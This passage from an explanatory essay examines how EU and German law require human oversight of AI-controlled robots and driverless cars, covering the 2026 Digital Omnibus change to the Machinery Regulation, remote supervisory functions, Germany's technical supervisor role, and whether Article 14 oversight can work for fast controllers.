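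If a security robot matched a visitor's face to a list of banned people, in a place where this is lawful, two employees would have to confirm the match before a guard could ask the visitor to leave. The robot could keep driving while they check, because the rule covers what the company does with the identification, not how the robot moves. The employees can also take their time, since the picture doesn't change while they look at it.

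Legislators chose to write an approval rule for only one kind of decision, which supports reading the rest of Article 14 as a duty to make supervision and intervention possible.

### What changed in July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to AI in products under Section A, alongside the product law. Most of these duties do not apply directly to AI in products under Section B, so any equivalent requirements have to be in the product law.

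The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B. For AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery, little of the AI Act now applies beyond its classification rule, an option for real-world testing and its closing provisions. Article 14 no longer applies directly to such AI.

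The replacement will come through delegated acts, detailed rules that the European Commission makes under powers granted by a law. The Commission must use them to add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements have to reflect:

- the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, record keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity;
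- its rules on quality management, the keeping of logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

These delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date that the AI Act's high-risk duties start for products that remain in Section A. The move therefore did not cancel a duty that manufacturers already had to meet. Until there are AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the relevant AI Act standards to show that they comply.

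The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act by objecting within two months. If the Commission adopts the act late or either institution objects, there could still be no direct equivalent of Article 14 for robots in August 2028. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements would still apply.

### Which robots may stay under the AI Act

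Section A still lists 11 product laws, including one on medical devices. A surgical robot may therefore remain under the AI Act, and a care robot may too if its purpose makes it a medical device. The Act's duties for such products also depend on whether an outside body must assess their safety.

A robot can also come under the AI Act because of what its AI is used for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, and the duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027. The 2026 exemption covers AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product. On that wording, the security robot's face recognition would stay under the AI Act even though the machinery law covers its wheels and brakes.

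The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directive covers them. It is unclear whether a home humanoid that cleans, carries and cooks is a household appliance. If it is, it might be exempt from the machinery rules. It might also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, because an outside assessment that concerns only radio interference no longer makes a product's AI high-risk. The directives' safety rules would still apply.

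The Machinery Regulation also excludes ordinary motor vehicles, machines designed for military or police purposes, and machines designed for research and temporary use in laboratories. The regulation would therefore cover many experimental robots only in versions made for sale.

Not all AI in a factory robot will face the new requirements. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely for convenience, automation or better performance is a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. A VLA that could drive an arm into somebody would probably be a safety component, while software that only chooses the order for unloading a dishwasher probably would not.

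But high-risk status for AI in a product also depends on whether an outside assessment is required. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer might argue that its VLA only moves the arm, while a conventional scanner and controller keep people safe. It might also argue that a network that stops learning before sale does not evolve. If either argument succeeded, the VLA might avoid both Article 14 and its replacement.

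### Duplicate rules and worker safety

The argument for the change is that the two laws overlapped. Both require a way to stop a robot safely, for instance, so a manufacturer might have had to document and assess the same stop control twice. According to the 2026 regulation, a single set of rules for the sector will be simpler, and protection must stay consistent with the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, states in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that, in principle, a manufacturer will not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

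The machinery change may have been a late addition. The title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (May 2026) names the AI Act and the civil aviation regulation but not the Machinery Regulation.

For workers, the main weakness is that the delegated acts do not have to reflect Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Even if a manufacturer supplied a good stop control and clear instructions, a warehouse could still give one untrained person 20 robots to watch. The Machinery Regulation lets member states make their own rules to protect workers who use machines, but that protection could differ between countries.

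Article 14 also covers risks to fundamental rights, whereas the new machinery requirements are to cover health and safety. A robot that films employees all day may never injure anyone, so its effect on their privacy could receive less attention.

In other respects the machinery law protects supervisors better. It applies from 20 January 2027, about a year and a half before the delegated acts are due. Its design principles include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and avoiding a pace of work set by the machine. Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also communicate to its operators in an understandable way what it is going to do and why. A robot that required 61 approvals in four minutes would be hard to reconcile with these principles.

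The regulation also requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations. Careless approval is a foreseeable error, so a manufacturer could not sensibly treat a reviewer's approval as the only protection against injury. The regulation also requires emergency stops to back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

### Supervising a mobile robot from a distance

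The Machinery Regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without permanent interaction by an operator. A delivery robot in a warehouse would fit this definition, but a robot arm bolted to the floor would not.

Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, which lets a person receive information and give limited orders remotely. The person does not have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate if the function is inactive. The supervisor may only:

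- stop the machine;
- start it;
- move it to a safe position and a safe state.

The supervisor can give even these orders only when the protective devices are working and the machine's movement and working area are visible, directly or through a camera. The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and must warn of dangerous or unforeseen situations, present or impending, that require intervention.

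The machine must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a supervisor's order. Depending on the risk assessment, it must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both. If a supervisor restarts a delivery robot without noticing somebody behind a shelf, the robot's sensors still have to prevent a collision.

These limits would exclude much of the remote help that robot companies now provide. An operator who steers a gripper to fix a badly folded shirt does more than stop, start or move the robot to safety. The regulation would probably treat that person as a driver, which includes someone who guides a machine by remote control. Remote control has different requirements, including an automatic stop if the driver loses control or an expected signal does not arrive.

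The section on supervision sets no maximum number of machines per person and no minimum warning time, though both matter in practice. If the kettle robot's supervisor got an alert when a child was 1.5 metres away, the alert would be a correct warning of impending danger but would come too late.

### The duties at 200 commands a second

A controller running at 200 Hz issues 5.76 million sets of joint targets in an eight-hour shift. A person reading them afterwards at one per second would need 200 eight-hour shifts. The legal duties therefore make sense only if people and software divide them.

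| Duty | What a person can do | What must be automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Understand abilities and limits (Article 14) | Learn them before the robot starts | Nothing |
| Monitor for faults (Article 14) | Notice slow problems, such as a stalled task | Detect a slip or an imminent collision |
| Interpret the output (Article 14) | Read a request, plan or subtask | Check joint targets against limits |
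| Override or reverse the output (Article 14) | Cancel a task or change the next step | Correct movements within milliseconds |
| Stop safely (both laws) | Press the button | Brake, keep balance and hold the load |
| Stay within the defined task and space (machinery law) | Define them in advance | Enforce them during movement |
| Detect people and obstacles (machinery law) | Choose and test the sensors, or put up a fence | Detect them and respond |
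| Record safety-related decisions (machinery law) | Examine the records after an incident | Store the data |

In Article 14, a robot's "output" could mean its plan or each joint target. A person can interpret and override a plan, but nobody can do either for each joint target, so the second reading would make Article 14 impossible to satisfy for any fast controller. The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" favours the first reading.

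Control systems with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy must stay within a defined task and movement space. As with AuthGuard-R's signed mission, people set the boundary and software enforces it. For the same systems, records of safety-related decisions made by safety software must remain available for a year. The regulation allows these records to be used only to show an authority that the machine complies, so an injured worker may not be able to obtain them under this rule.

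Stopping is the clearest example of why a robot needs both human oversight and automatic control. A person can decide that the robot should stop, but only software can keep it upright with a full kettle in its hand. The machinery law normally requires a machine to cut power to its actuators once it has stopped, which would make many humanoids fall. But it also allows an operational stop that leaves the power on, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. The law also requires that no moving part or held object falls.

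### Germany's technical supervisor

German law on driverless cars gives a remote person a power closer to approval. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains that a 2021 law allows such cars in operating areas the authorities have approved. The cars drive without constant human monitoring and must be able to reach a safe state by themselves, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

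The law also creates the role of technical supervisor. Under the Bundestag's wording of section 1f of the Road Traffic Act, this person assesses an alternative driving manoeuvre and enables the car to perform it. For example, if a delivery van blocks the lane, the car might propose to drive round it across a solid line. The supervisor can judge the manoeuvre as a whole, while the car controls the steering and braking.

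Whether the supervisor can make that judgement carefully depends on whether the car is moving. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) defines a "minimal-risk state", in which the car is stationary with its hazard lights on. The car can enter this state by itself or when the supervisor initiates it. However, section 1f, which sets out the supervisor's task, does not itself require the car to be stationary when the supervisor releases a manoeuvre. It refers to section 1e for these manoeuvres, so the required state has to come from that section.

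The supervisor can spend half a minute checking for oncoming traffic if the car is already waiting behind the van, but releasing the car while it is still driving towards the van is another emergency decision. Waiting also carries risk, since a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance.

Releasing a manoeuvre also differs from driving by remote control, for which Germany issued a separate regulation in 2025. A remote driver has to respond continuously and so depends on a fast connection, whereas a supervisor who releases a manoeuvre makes one decision and the car carries it out. For robots, the nearest equivalent to releasing a manoeuvre is an action gate before a subtask, with the robot standing safely while it waits.

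### Whether Article 14 can work for fast systems

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better AI can be harder to supervise, because people come to trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when one fails. According to the essay, Article 14 of the Act neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems.

The first half of that objection is too strong, because Article 14 names automation bias. The second half is harder to answer. The provider has to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but if Bainbridge was right about rare faults, awareness does not keep anyone alert. A supervisor trained on automation bias could still miss a failing robot later the same day.

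Article 14 covers information, the power to override and a safe stop, but it also lacks any measure of time. Any standard for timing has to come from the requirement that oversight be "effective", and people disagree about how much that word implies about timing.

On a strict reading, a person must be able to prevent the harm while the system is running. A robot whose collisions develop in half a second would not meet this requirement, however good its stop button. This reading would stop companies from presenting an observer who cannot intervene in time as a safeguard. It would also rule out automatic emergency braking, which is useful because it acts faster than a person can.

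A broader reading also counts oversight that people set in advance, as in Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking with adjustable settings. Article 14 partly supports this reading because it allows measures that the provider builds in before sale. But if adjustable settings were sufficient, almost any robot that has them would comply. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system during use, so choosing the settings once and leaving would not be enough.

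The more workable reading combines the two. People set and test the limits for fast movements, software enforces those limits, and a supervisor oversees anything slow enough for a person to judge, such as the choice of task or a decision to restart. The machinery law already divides the work in much this way. The manufacturer would still have to show that the automatic part works, because no supervisor could make up for its failure.

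Technical standards could settle some of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) reported that European and international bodies were still developing standards to guide compliance tests. A checklist could confirm that a robot has a stop button and a trained supervisor, but not that the supervisor would press the button in time. To test that, someone would have to stage failures without warning, late in an ordinary shift, and measure how many the supervisor caught and what the robot did next.

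Without such tests, the overseer may become a "liability sponge", someone whose main function is to absorb responsibility for a system they cannot control. This is close to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. If an accident happened, a company could blame it on the named, trained person with the stop button.

Article 14 does not decide who pays compensation or faces prosecution, but it could make it harder to blame the overseer, because it makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee effectively. If timed tests showed that nobody could have stopped the robot, they would be evidence against the provider's design and in the overseer's favour. However, a company could also use the article to shift blame onto the overseer if a court accepted the stop button and the training certificate as proof of effective oversight.

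Under German road law, a vehicle's keeper remains liable for the risk the vehicle creates even when it drives itself, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim compensation without proving that the technical supervisor made a mistake. The supervisor also has legal duties and can be liable, and insurers and manufacturers still have to settle how to share the cost between them.
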